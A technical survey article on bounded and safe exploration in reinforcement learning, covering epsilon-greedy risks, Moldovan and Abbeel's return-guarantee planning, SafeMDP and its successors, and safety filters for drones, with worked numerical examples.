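# Bounded exploration: keeping reinforcement learning agents within safe, recoverable states

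## What bounded exploration is and why learning agents need it

Bounded exploration is an approach to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The designer marks out a region where even a bad action does limited harm or leaves the program able to recover, and the program may try anything inside that region. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named the approach. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) had already worked out how a learner can explore without losing the ability to return to where it started.

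An agent is a learning program together with whatever body it steers. At each step it observes the state of its world, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. The standard model of such a world is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each possible action. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small MDPs in which the agent moves left, right, up or down on a grid of at most ten by ten cells.

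At the start, the agent does not know the transition probabilities, and often does not know the rewards either. It has to learn them by acting, so it must sometimes explore, which means choosing an action that looks worse than the best one it knows. An agent that never explores keeps repeating the first acceptable action it found.

### Why ordinary exploration is dangerous

The simplest recipe is called epsilon-greedy. Most of the time the agent takes the action it currently rates best, and with a small probability ε it picks one at random. Put such an agent on a grid, at the edge of a pit, with ε = 0.1. One of its four moves leads into the pit, and suppose it has already learned never to choose that move on purpose. It can still pick it by chance:

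risk per step = 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025

risk over 100 steps at the edge = 1 − (1 − 0.025)^100 ≈ 0.92

By step 28 the agent is more likely than not to have fallen into the pit, even though its value estimates accounted for the pit from the start. Lowering ε to 0.01 only delays the fall. The risk drops to 22% over 100 steps but is back at 92% over 1,000, and the agent learns more slowly.

Something like this happened in one of the simulated environments that Leike and colleagues built, an island where the agent is a robot that breaks when it enters the water. They trained two well-known learning algorithms on it, A2C and Rainbow (which uses epsilon-greedy exploration). Both stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning to reach the goal. The simulator restored the broken robot at the start of the next episode, which would not happen with a physical robot.

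More sophisticated exploration can be more dangerous than random exploration. Many algorithms plan with an exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting states the agent knows little about. The R-max agent (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts with a model in which every action in every state returns the maximum possible reward, and corrects the model through observation. Until the agent has tried stepping into the pit, that step has the maximum reward in its model, so it plans a route there, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent falls in only by accident. Amodei and colleagues argue more generally that an agent may do more harm by following a bad policy coherently over many steps than by acting randomly.

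An algorithm like that works well if the MDP is ergodic, an assumption that theorists tend to make in passing. An MDP is ergodic if, for any two states s and s′, some policy leads from s to s′ with probability 1. The agent can then eventually recover from any mistake, so optimism about the unknown is a good way to learn fast. The pit is a trap, a state (or group of states) that the agent cannot leave. A single trap makes an MDP non-ergodic, and the guarantees for ordinary exploration then no longer hold. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in problems of practical interest, such as flying a robot helicopter, which cannot take off again after a crash.

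Training in a simulator lets an agent fall without doing real damage. Much of the field trains agents this way, and some of the resulting policies transfer to physical robots. Amodei and colleagues recommend it too, but expect that some real-world exploration will always be necessary, because no simulator captures every complex situation. The agent must then explore the situations the simulator got wrong, which are the ones it has learned least about.

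### The 2016 proposal

Bounded exploration is the fourth of six approaches to safe exploration that the survey describes. If the designers know that a certain part of the state space is safe, and that even the worst action within it would be recoverable or cause only bounded harm, they can let the agent run freely there.

Being able to recover is different from limiting harm. A cleaning robot that wedges itself under a sofa does almost no harm, but it is stuck. The word "worst" also matters, because an average can hide a dangerous action. At the edge of the pit, three of the four moves are safe, so the average action looks acceptable, but an agent that picks at random will eventually choose the fourth and fall in.

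The survey's example is a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, flying high enough that a human or another policy has ample time to rescue it. To illustrate with invented but plausible figures, suppose the worst thing the learner can do from a hover is cut the motors, and the rescuer needs one second to take over and can then slow the fall by 5 metres per second every second. In the first second the drone drops 4.9 metres and reaches 9.8 metres per second. Braking takes another 9.6 metres, so a hovering drone is safe above roughly 15 metres. If the rescuer needs two seconds, the drone needs 58 metres. (A drone that can flip over and thrust downwards needs more.) A drone already descending at 9.8 metres per second needs 53 metres even with the one-second rescuer. The safe region is therefore a set of states defined by velocity as well as altitude.

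Which states are recoverable also depends on what kind of rescue is available. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice learning to fly a radio-controlled helicopter who, unlike the quadcopter, stays low enough that shutting the machine down would still land it safely. Both strategies make sense, because a competent pilot has time to take over when the aircraft is high, and switching it off is enough when it is near the ground. The dangerous heights are in between, too low for the first rescue and too high for the second.

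Amodei and colleagues suggest using a model of the dynamics to predict whether an action would take the agent outside the safe states. With this check, the worst available action no longer has to be safe. The agent can stand at the edge of the pit, for example, as long as the check rules out the move that leads into it. The check is only as good as the model, though, and an agent explores because its model is incomplete.

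The survey gives three definitions of "safe" from earlier work. The first requires the agent to stay within an ergodic region of the state space, so that its actions are reversible, even if the environment as a whole is not ergodic. The second requires the probability of a huge negative reward to stay below some small value. The third measures safety with a function separate from performance, and requires the agent to keep that function within its constraints with high probability.

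These definitions classify some ordinary cases differently. A delivery robot that enters a harmless courtyard through a door that locks behind it violates reversibility, but the other definitions may allow this. If a robot knocks into a child and rolls back to where it was, and the state records only the robot's position, the episode counts as reversible. Only a penalty or a safety function that covers collisions will account for the harm.

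In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) grant that ergodicity is a fair rule of thumb for some robots, but object that it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. How much this matters depends on the job. For a planetary rover, missing a good irreversible action is better than losing the rover. But for a machine that cuts, glues or mixes chemicals, nearly every useful action is irreversible, so a strict ergodicity requirement would prevent it from doing its job.

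### Overrides, trusted policies and cost budgets

A common shortcut is to hard-code behavior that avoids foreseeable disasters. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot helicopter that might override its learned policy and spin up its propellers to gain height whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but the paper argues that a full list is probably infeasible for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. If designers leave a danger off the list, the override won't prevent a crash. Bounded exploration instead restricts the agent to states known to be safe, so leaving out a safe state only deprives the agent of a chance to learn. It can still lead to a crash if designers wrongly list a dangerous state as safe.

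Trusted policy oversight, the survey's next entry, is closer to bounded exploration. The designer has a trusted policy and a model of the environment, and limits exploration to actions that the trusted policy rates as recoverable. The agent may dive towards the ground, for example, if it has time to pull out. The drone that is 20 metres up and descending at 9.8 metres per second is far outside the safe region worked out above, which had to allow for a full second of the worst possible action. But if the trusted policy checks each action in advance and can take over at once, the drone can keep diving for another half second. It would fall 4.9 metres in that time at the same speed and another 9.6 while pulling out, a total of 14.5 of its 20 metres. The two approaches differ less than their separate entries suggest, because the quadcopter also needed a rescuer, and later work with backup controllers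 combines the two ideas.

The sharpest contrast is with training under a limit on expected cost. Each unsafe event incurs a cost c, which the designer keeps apart from the reward, and the agent maximises reward subject to

E[ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ] ≤ d

where T is the length of an episode and d is the budget. Ray and colleagues proposed constraints of this family as the main formalism for safe exploration, and released Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots that must move among hazards. In their experiments an unsafe step cost 1, an episode lasted 1,000 steps and d was 25. An agent could touch something it should not on one step in forty and still pass. That is 0.025 per step, by coincidence exactly the rate at which the agent at the edge of the pit falls in. For brushing against a vase the budget is reasonable. For a pit it is hopeless.

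A limit on expected cost also allows extreme episodes. A policy that completes 99 episodes without any cost and spends all 1,000 steps of the hundredth inside a hazard has an average cost of 10, well within the budget. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to this formulation because it can still permit rare catastrophes on individual runs. The agent can also cause harm before it learns an acceptable policy. Ray and colleagues wanted low costs during training too, and measured them, but they conceded that standard agents with neither a model nor a stored memory of past steps "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

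The field has changed less since 2019 than one might expect. *Safety Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. According to *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), it is now the most widely used benchmark for safe learning in continuous control, and a limit on expected cumulative cost is still the most widely adopted approach. The much faster benchmark introduced in *CRAX* keeps the budget of 25. Tomilin and colleagues also tracked four constrained methods through training to see what final scores conceal. In a task where a simulated humanoid must run without breaking a speed limit, all four ended within the budget, but three had exceeded it during training, one of them by more than the entire budget on average. The method that stayed within it barely learned the task. In two navigation tasks, all four noticeably exceeded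 the budget because, as Tomilin and colleagues explain, the agent must discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. An agent that learns about a pit this way has to fall into it first.

Other work aims to keep agents safe throughout learning. Oh and colleagues used a safety filter, which replaces unsafe actions before the agent carries them out, and recorded no violations during training on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Their proof assumes that the filter is perfect and that the agent starts inside the safe set. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample a set of possible dynamics and have the agent satisfy its constraints under all of them at once. They tested this method in simulation and on real robots, and their guarantee holds with high probability under regularity conditions.

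### What the designer has to settle

The designer of a bounded explorer has to decide what must never happen. For the quadcopter, this is hitting the ground, but for other machines it may take much longer to write down. The agent also needs a starting state that someone knows is safe before learning begins. The hardest part is judging an action that nobody has tried. A rule that allows only actions with familiar outcomes leaves nothing to explore. Any looser rule has to infer the outcome from something other than experience of that action.

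The agent must also be able to get back from the states it explores. In the drone example, one extra second of delay in the rescue raised the safe height from 15 metres to 58, which would have left a drone in a low hall no room to learn. Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as this ability to return.

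## Planning so that the agent can always return: Moldovan and Abbeel's method

The operator of a robot helicopter may have to recall it at any moment, for instance because fuel is running low. Moldovan and Abbeel built their definition of safety around that moment. The agent leaves a home state s₀ and explores by following an outbound policy πₒ. At a random time T the recall comes, and the agent switches to a return policy πᵣ, which tries to bring it home. In place of the true transition probabilities P, it has only a belief β, a probability distribution over the possible dynamics of its environment. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

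E_β E_πₒ [ Pr( the agent reaches s₀ | it starts from S_T and follows πᵣ ) ] ≥ δ

S_T is the agent's state when it is recalled. The probability in the brackets is its chance of getting home from there, and the expectations average that chance over the outbound journey, the recall time and all the worlds the agent considers possible. The designer chooses δ, the safety level. Moldovan and Abbeel let it be less than 1 because a physical machine nearly always has some tiny chance of breaking, whatever it does.

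They assume that the recall is equally likely at every step, with probability 1 − γ. If γ is 0.99, it comes after about 100 steps on average. Because safety is averaged over the recall time, a policy that takes no risks for 400 steps and then dives into a pit is still 0.98-safe, since the probability that the recall comes after step 400 is only 0.99^400, or 1.8%. This loophole matters less in practice because their agent makes a new plan after every step and never reaches the 400th step of an old one.

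### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel show that a designer cannot always keep an agent safe by listing the safe states and forbidding the rest. In their small example MDP, two policies start with the same action and pass through the same state. One policy is safe at level 0.8, while the other repeats a risky action until the agent is certain to end up in a trap. The danger in the shared state therefore depends on how often the agent takes the risk, as at the edge of the pit. A list of safe states does work if the agent may take only actions that have no chance of leading out of the listed states, since repetition then adds no risk. Several later methods rely on such lists.

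The formula requires a single return policy for all possible worlds because an agent may be unable to find its way home even if every world contains one. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and in both the agent can walk to a junction with two exits. The left exit leads home in one world and the right exit in the other, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in. If a wrong choice is final, the agent gets home only half the time, although both worlds contain a way home.

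The third idea is to average the possible dynamics and plan as if the average were the truth. For example, a door may have locked behind the agent. In half of the possible worlds it opens at every push, and in the other half it never opens. The averaged model instead gives each push an independent 0.5 chance of opening the door, so an agent that keeps pushing eventually gets out with probability 1, when the true probability is 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel give a three-state counterexample in which averaging fails in the same way. They also criticise two earlier methods for judging safety by the best estimate of the dynamics without considering how uncertain that estimate is.

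### Why the exact problem is too hard

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that planning with the exact definition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Their proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. The input is a logical formula such as (x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w), with three terms in each bracket, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every bracket true.

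They turn the formula into a landscape. Each bracket becomes a row of three states, one for each term, and the agent can move on from a state only if its term is true. The belief gives every combination of true and false the same probability. Home is at one end of the rows. The agent goes directly to the other end and waits there for the recall, after which it has to come back through every row. It has some chance of succeeding if and only if some combination makes the whole formula true. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the trip is safe at even the smallest positive level could therefore solve 3SAT quickly too. (Strictly speaking, the construction shows that it is hard to check this particular trip. An agent that never leaves home is trivially safe.)

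### The version a computer can solve

The averaged dynamics are easy to plan with but too optimistic, as the door shows. Moldovan and Abbeel keep them and add a penalty for every uncertain transition. If p(s′ | s, a) is the average of P(s′ | s, a) under the belief, the penalty is

σ(s, a) = Σ_s′ E_β[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ]

The penalty is zero if the agent already knows the transition probabilities, and negative otherwise. With the penalties included, the chance of getting home calculated from the averaged model is never too high.

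An earlier workshop paper by Moldovan and Abbeel shows where the formula comes from. An exact correction would multiply each deviation P − p by the agent's chance of returning home from s′. That chance is hard to compute, but it lies between 0 and 1. The cautious choice is to assume the worst case, which is a chance of 1 where the deviation is negative and 0 where it is positive, so only the negative deviations remain.

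The conference version has a misprint in Theorem 2, which has "max" where Algorithm 1, on the previous page, correctly has "min". With "max", the penalty for uncertainty would become a bonus, and the agent's probability of getting through the door would come out as 2. The revised full version has "min" in both places.

The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

1. The agent observes its surroundings, updates its belief and takes its current state as home.
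2. It computes the exploration bonuses and the penalties from the new belief.
3. It finds the best return policy in the averaged model, where reaching home earns 1 and ends the trip, and each uncertain transition incurs its penalty. This gives a value v(s) for every state, a lower bound on the chance of getting home from there.
4. It finds the outbound policy that collects the most reward and bonus, subject to

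   E[ Σ_t γ^t ( (1 − γ) v(s_t) + γ σ(s_t, a_t) ) ] ≥ δ

5. It takes one action and starts again, until there is nothing left to explore.

In the constraint, (1 − γ) v(s_t) accounts for the possibility that the recall comes at step t, and γ σ(s_t, a_t) penalizes uncertain transitions on the way out. Step 3 is an ordinary MDP and step 4 is a constrained one, and linear programming solves both efficiently. The solution to step 4 often chooses between actions at random, which sometimes made the agent wander in the experiments. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore have the agent take whichever of those actions scores best on safety. The method works with any exploration algorithm that uses a bonus, including R-max.

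### A worked example

Moldovan and Abbeel illustrate the method on a grid where each square has a height from 1 to 5. Until the agent sees a square, it treats all heights as equally likely. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of all neighbouring squares.

In one of these worlds there is much to discover in the east, but the way back from there leads through an unseen square south of the start. At one of its five possible heights that square blocks the way, so the way back is open with probability 0.8. Moldovan and Abbeel report that the agent refuses to go east at δ = 1 and does go at δ ≤ 0.6. They do not print the calculation. The following reconstruction, which leaves out discounting, gives the same threshold:

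penalty per attempt = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

expected number of attempts in the averaged model = 1 / 0.8 = 1.25

lower bound on the chance of return = 1 − 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.6

The penalty has a factor of 2 because its formula counts both possible outcomes of an attempt, getting through and staying put. A square that is too high stays too high, so trying again after a failure is pointless, but the averaged model gives each attempt a fresh chance of success. Without the penalty, the chance of return under that model would be 1. The true chance is 0.8 and the bound is 0.6, so an agent that may accept a 30% risk rejects a trip with a 20% risk.

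More generally, if the way back depends on one step that is open with probability p, the bound is 2p − 1. An agent with δ = 0.98 must therefore be 99% sure of the step. The overestimates of risk add up along a route. Ten such steps, each independently open with probability 0.99, give a true chance of 90% and a bound of 80%. Moldovan and Abbeel acknowledge that their penalty is twice as large as necessary in these grid worlds. The excess makes the agent explore less than it safely could, but the bound never overstates a plan's safety.

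The agent can reconsider a move it has refused. In another of their grid worlds, it first rejects a move to the south-east because it knows of no way back. After exploring elsewhere and seeing more of the map, it finds that the move is safe. Moldovan and Abbeel also ran a version of R-max, adapted to this kind of grid, in the same world. It makes two moves without checking for a way back. The first is safe, but the second leaves it stuck.

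### Why caution explored more

Moldovan and Abbeel also compared explorers on randomly generated grids, from 10 by 10 squares (1,000 runs) to 40 by 40 (20 runs). On average, walls made between 20% and 60% of the squares inaccessible. The agent with the safety constraint uncovered a larger fraction of the grid than the same agent without it.

Their larger experiment simulated a rover, modelled on NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, on a real 2 km by 1 km piece of Martian terrain divided into 20-metre squares. The rover can stand on a slope of 45 degrees without tipping over but can climb only 5 degrees without slipping, so it can go down many slopes that it cannot climb back up. Radio signals from Earth take 16.6 minutes to arrive, and in that time the rover can drive about 20 metres, so it has to judge the next slope by itself. It started with a height map made from orbit and could measure nearby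 heights much more accurately. Moldovan and Abbeel ran the simulation for 15,000 steps and recorded how far the entropy of the rover's height map, a measure of the remaining uncertainty, had fallen.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 |

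Even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained one, which soon got stuck in a crater. A stuck rover has nothing new to measure, so the earlier it gets stuck, the less it learns. Loosening the constraint helped up to a point, because it opened up more terrain. The rover at 0.70 learned the most, and at δ = 1 the method could not explore this terrain. A rover that had to meet the 0.98 level only in the averaged model, without the penalties, did as badly as the unconstrained one, so the problem with the door matters in practice.

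The Mars result is weak evidence for the safety guarantee because Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the rover learned but did not report how often it got stuck at each safety level. They also give only one figure per level, for one stretch of terrain, so luck may account for part of the large gap between the results at the 0.90 and 0.70 levels.

### How far the guarantee reaches

In step 1 of the algorithm, the agent takes its current state as home, and it does so again every time it replans. The constraint therefore ensures that the rover can probably get back to where it is now, but not necessarily to its landing site. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) similarly describes one form of bounded exploration as taking only actions that "probably allow returning to the current state".

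At δ = 1 the difference is harmless. If the agent can certainly undo each move, it can undo them one after another and get back to the start. Moldovan and Abbeel used that level in their workshop experiments. Below 1, the risks accumulate. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.98 makes 50 independent decisions and each one uses the full 2% allowance. The chance that nothing goes wrong is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

Most moves will use far less than that, since they cross ground the agent already knows, and the penalty overstates the risk of the others. But the algorithm doesn't keep a running total of the risk. An agent that has fallen into a crater treats the crater floor as its new home, and every move it can undo inside the crater then counts as safe.

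Keeping the landing site as home would not solve the problem by itself. After taking a risky move and finding that it could still return, the agent could take another 2% risk on its next decision. The designer would have to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the decisions. To keep the overall risk at 2% over 50 decisions, each could carry a risk of only about 0.04%, and the agent would have to turn down many more moves.

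Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, distinguish a guarantee of safety at each step from one that covers the whole run. They point out that an algorithm that is safe only with high probability at each step is certain to take a dangerous action if it runs long enough. They require their algorithm to keep the entire run safe with high probability, however long it lasts.

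### Computing cost and small worlds

The agent must solve its planning problems again after every action. At about six seconds per step, the 15,000-step run at δ = 0.98 takes about a day of computing for a map of 5,000 squares. That may be acceptable for a slow rover, but a helicopter cannot wait six seconds between actions. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, object that solving a large linear program at every step is demanding even for small state spaces. They kept the idea of ergodicity and looked for a way to enforce it with less computation.

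Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, object that such methods work only in small, discrete MDPs where exact planning is easy. They let the agent learn its return policy by trial and error, alongside the policy for the task. Before each action, the agent estimates how well the return policy would do afterwards, and if the estimate is too low, it cancels the action and heads back. On a simulated running robot that could jump off a cliff, this cut manual resets to about a tenth of the number standard training needed. Some resets were still needed because early in training the return policy is poor and can fail to recognise a dangerous state. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested this method and several others while making the environment steadily less reversible. Learned return policies worked only while mistakes were easy to undo, and all the methods that had to work without resets,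 as well as all the safe-learning methods, ended up trapped.

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent can avoid a trap it has never fallen into, but only because it already has a function that computes the dynamics from visible features of the states. Roderick and colleagues note this requirement, though they credit Moldovan and Abbeel with the only earlier method for dynamics that are both unknown and random. On the grid, the function is the rule that the agent can climb at most one level, so it only has to learn the heights of the squares. If it also had to learn how high it could climb, it could see a cliff and still not know whether it could get back up.

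## Enlarging the safe region and guarding its edge

A planetary rover can stop at any moment and moves predictably, but it has to learn which ground is safe. It can start from a few safe states and add more as it takes measurements. The designer of a descending drone already knows that it must avoid hitting the ground, but the drone cannot stop at once and the wind can push it off course. The designer can instead compute in advance the states from which a rescue is still possible, let the learner fly freely among them, and take over at the edge.

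### Growing a safe set from measurements

Turchetta and colleagues built an algorithm, SafeMDP, for the rover's problem. The agent knows exactly where each action leads, but it does not know the safety value r(s) of each state, which it can only measure with some noise. It must never enter a state where r(s) is below a threshold h. Because the transitions are known, the agent can look for a way back by searching a graph of states, without Moldovan and Abbeel's linear programs.

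It begins with a safe seed, a set of states the designer knows to be above the threshold. The agent must be able to get from any of them to any other without leaving the set. A single state is enough if some action keeps the agent there.

To judge a state it has never visited, the agent relies on the assumption that nearby states have similar safety values. A Gaussian process turns the measurements into an estimate μ(s) for every state and a standard deviation σ(s), which together give an interval:

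μ(s) ± √β · σ(s)

The confidence factor β sets how cautious the agent is. Call the bottom of the interval l(s) and the top u(s). The algorithm also uses a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how much r can change per metre. A new state s joins the safe set if it passes three tests:

- **Safe:** for some state s′ already in the set, l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h.
- **Reachable:** one action leads from the set to s.
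- **Returnable:** a path leads from s back to the set, through states that pass the first test.

The agent then chooses where to measure next from the "expanders", the states in the safe set that would let it certify at least one new state if their true value were at the top of the interval. It picks the expander with the widest interval, drives there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates the set. It stops when no expanders remain or all their intervals are narrow enough.

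In a small example, cells are 1 metre apart in a row, the threshold is 0, and the Lipschitz constant is 0.5 per metre. The lower bound at cell A is 0.8.

cell B, 1 m from A: 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3, certified

cell C, 2 m from A: 0.8 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.2, not certified

The agent drives to B and measures 0.4 (ignoring noise). The bound for C rises to 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is still too low, so the safe region stops growing there. C may be safe, since its true value could be as high as 0.9, but the agent cannot tell from B, however often it measures. With a finer grid, a cell halfway between B and C would have a bound of 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the agent could go there and measure again.

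Suppose B lies below a ledge that the agent can drop down but not climb. B's bound is still 0.3 and B is still one step away, but the agent does not enter it because it could not return. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's agent, it can change this decision later, in this case once it has certified every cell of a ramp that leads back up.

### What the theorem costs, and the test on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state during the whole run. It also finds the entire safely reachable region, up to the chosen accuracy, in a finite number of measurements. This is a stronger promise than Moldovan and Abbeel's, whose risks add up from one decision to the next. The price is the confidence factor that the proof requires:

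β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t / p)

Here t is the number of measurements, p is the permitted probability of failure, B limits how irregular r can be, and γ_t is the most information t measurements could give about r. For p = 5% and t = 100, the second term is about 130,000 × γ_t. Even if γ_t were 1, the interval would extend 360 standard deviations each way. The rover in the experiment measured heights with a standard error of 7.5 cm, so a single measurement would leave an uncertainty of about 27 metres, while the rover had to recognise a rise of 47 cm.

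For the experiment they therefore fixed β at 2, which by their formula gives an interval of about 1.4 standard deviations on each side of the mean. A normally distributed value falls below such an interval about 8% of the time. They also judged safety from the Gaussian process alone and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. They say this aims at safety in each iteration, not over the whole run, so the theorem does not cover the practical variant they tested.

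The task was Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars rover again, but with 1-metre grid squares instead of 20-metre ones. The rover can climb slopes of 30 degrees, but the algorithm limited it to 25. Safety depends on the rover's direction of travel as well as its location, so Turchetta and colleagues added an extra state for every action. The area measured 120 by 70 metres and included a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave. Each explorer ran for 525 iterations or until it first attempted an unsafe move.

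| Explorer | What happened |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater |
| No preference for expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| No returnability test | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

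The comparison is good evidence that each part of the algorithm is useful. We can infer much less from it about how often SafeMDP would fail, because it covers one piece of terrain and Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration at this resolution.

### Cheaper estimates and slippery ground

The time needed to compute a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the measurements makes it take eight times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance λ of each cell. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps running totals for every cell and updates only the cells near a new measurement, so the time per update doesn't grow as measurements accumulate.

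The uncertainty of this estimate is Lλ plus a term for noise. More measurements shrink the noise term but not Lλ. In the example above, a λ of 1 metre would add a permanent 0.5 to the uncertainty. An average reading of 0.8 at A would then give a lower bound of at most 0.3, and the agent could no longer certify B. A smaller λ adds less uncertainty but lets fewer cells share each measurement. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations. The designer also has to know the Lipschitz constant.

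Murali and colleagues tested CoLSafe-MDP on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe. Exploration took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP, a later method that also relies on Gaussian processes. The speedup is expected from the design. CoLSafe-MDP committed no safety violations and SNO-MDP committed one, but that difference is too small to show that the new method is safer. Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states, but this claim rests on a count of 1,979, which is impossible on a grid of 1,600 cells.

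Both SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP assume that an action always has the same result, but a rover on sand may skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows random transitions if the agent knows their probabilities. A state now counts as returnable only if the agent can get back to the old safe set with probability 1. The algorithm starts with all states that pass the safety test and keeps those where some action has a chance of bringing the agent closer to the old safe set and no chance of taking it outside the tested states. A skid could still land the agent in a state that has just been removed, so the algorithm repeats the check on the remaining states until it removes no more. The states that are left are returnable. A path one cell wide between two drops fails this check if the rover can slip sideways, even though SafeMDP would accept it.

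Shinde and colleagues tested their method on a grid where the robot moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. It reached its goal in all 80 trials without violating the safety threshold. GoOSE, a goal-directed successor to SafeMDP that ignores randomness, succeeded in 35% of trials and violated the threshold in the other 65%. Tracking exact sets takes too much computation in continuous space, so there Shinde and colleagues drop the guarantee that the robot can return. In that setting, their robot violated the threshold in 6.82% of runs, compared with 49.8% for the baseline.

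### Guarding the edge

Measuring cell by cell does not suit a drone, because its momentum may make a crash unavoidable before it touches anything. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) assume the designer already knows which states are failures, roughly how the machine moves, and a bound on the disturbances. They treat safety as a game in which the controller must avoid failure under the worst disturbance within that bound.

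Let l(x) be the margin in state x, positive outside the failure region and negative inside it. For the drone, l is its height above the ground. The value function is the smallest margin that will ever occur if both sides play as well as they can:

V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of [ the lowest l on the path from x ]

The safe set consists of all states where V(x) ≥ 0. No larger set is safe, because from any state outside this one the worst disturbance leads to failure whatever the controller does. A safety filter only has to pass the learner's action when V(x) > 0 and otherwise substitute the action of a backup controller, which steers towards higher values of V. Inside the safe set, the learner can act at random to explore, and it can use any learning algorithm. This is very close to what Amodei and colleagues proposed, except that the designer computes the safe region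 instead of already knowing it.

For a drone at height z that is descending at speed v and can brake at a guaranteed rate a, the value function has a simple form:

V = z − v² / (2a)

If the guaranteed braking is 5 m/s² and the drone is descending at 4 m/s, it needs 16 / 10 = 1.6 metres to stop. At 1.7 metres it is still safe, with V = 0.1. Suppose the filter decides every 0.1 seconds and the learner wants to hold its speed until the next decision. That would leave the drone at 1.3 metres when it needs 1.6, so the filter brakes. A tenth of a second later the drone is at 1.325 metres and descending at 3.5 m/s. It now needs 1.225 metres, and the margin is still 10 cm. (In theory the filter could wait until V reaches 0, but a digital controller has to look one step ahead.)

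The guaranteed braking is the deceleration the rotors can achieve in the worst gust the designer allows for. If only 2 m/s² can be guaranteed, the drone needs 16 / 4 = 4 metres to stop, so at 1.7 metres it is far outside the safe set. A wide bound on disturbances therefore leaves little room to learn, but if the bound is too narrow, a gust can exceed it and the guarantee no longer holds. Fisac and colleagues use a Gaussian process to estimate the disturbance from flight data and recompute the safe set as the estimate improves. They tested this on a real quadrotor.

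Switching abruptly at the edge can also make a machine jerk back and forth when the learner keeps pushing against the edge, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. A control barrier function instead limits how fast the margin may shrink, and the filter picks the allowed action closest to the learner's. Suppose the drone's V may fall by at most 10 × V per second. At 4 m/s, the learner is free as long as V is 0.4 metres or more. At 0.1 metres the drone has to brake at 3.75 m/s² or harder, and at zero it has to brake at the full 5 m/s². The motion is smoother, but the learner loses some freedom before it reaches the edge.

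### Too many dimensions

Few machines have a value function that can be written as a one-line formula. The usual method divides the state space into a grid and computes V at every point. With 100 points per dimension, the drone's height and speed need 10,000 points. A full model of a quadrotor has twelve dimensions (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation) and would need 10²⁴ points. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit of grid methods at fewer than six dimensions. Wang and colleagues use a grid method for a model car with five dimensions.

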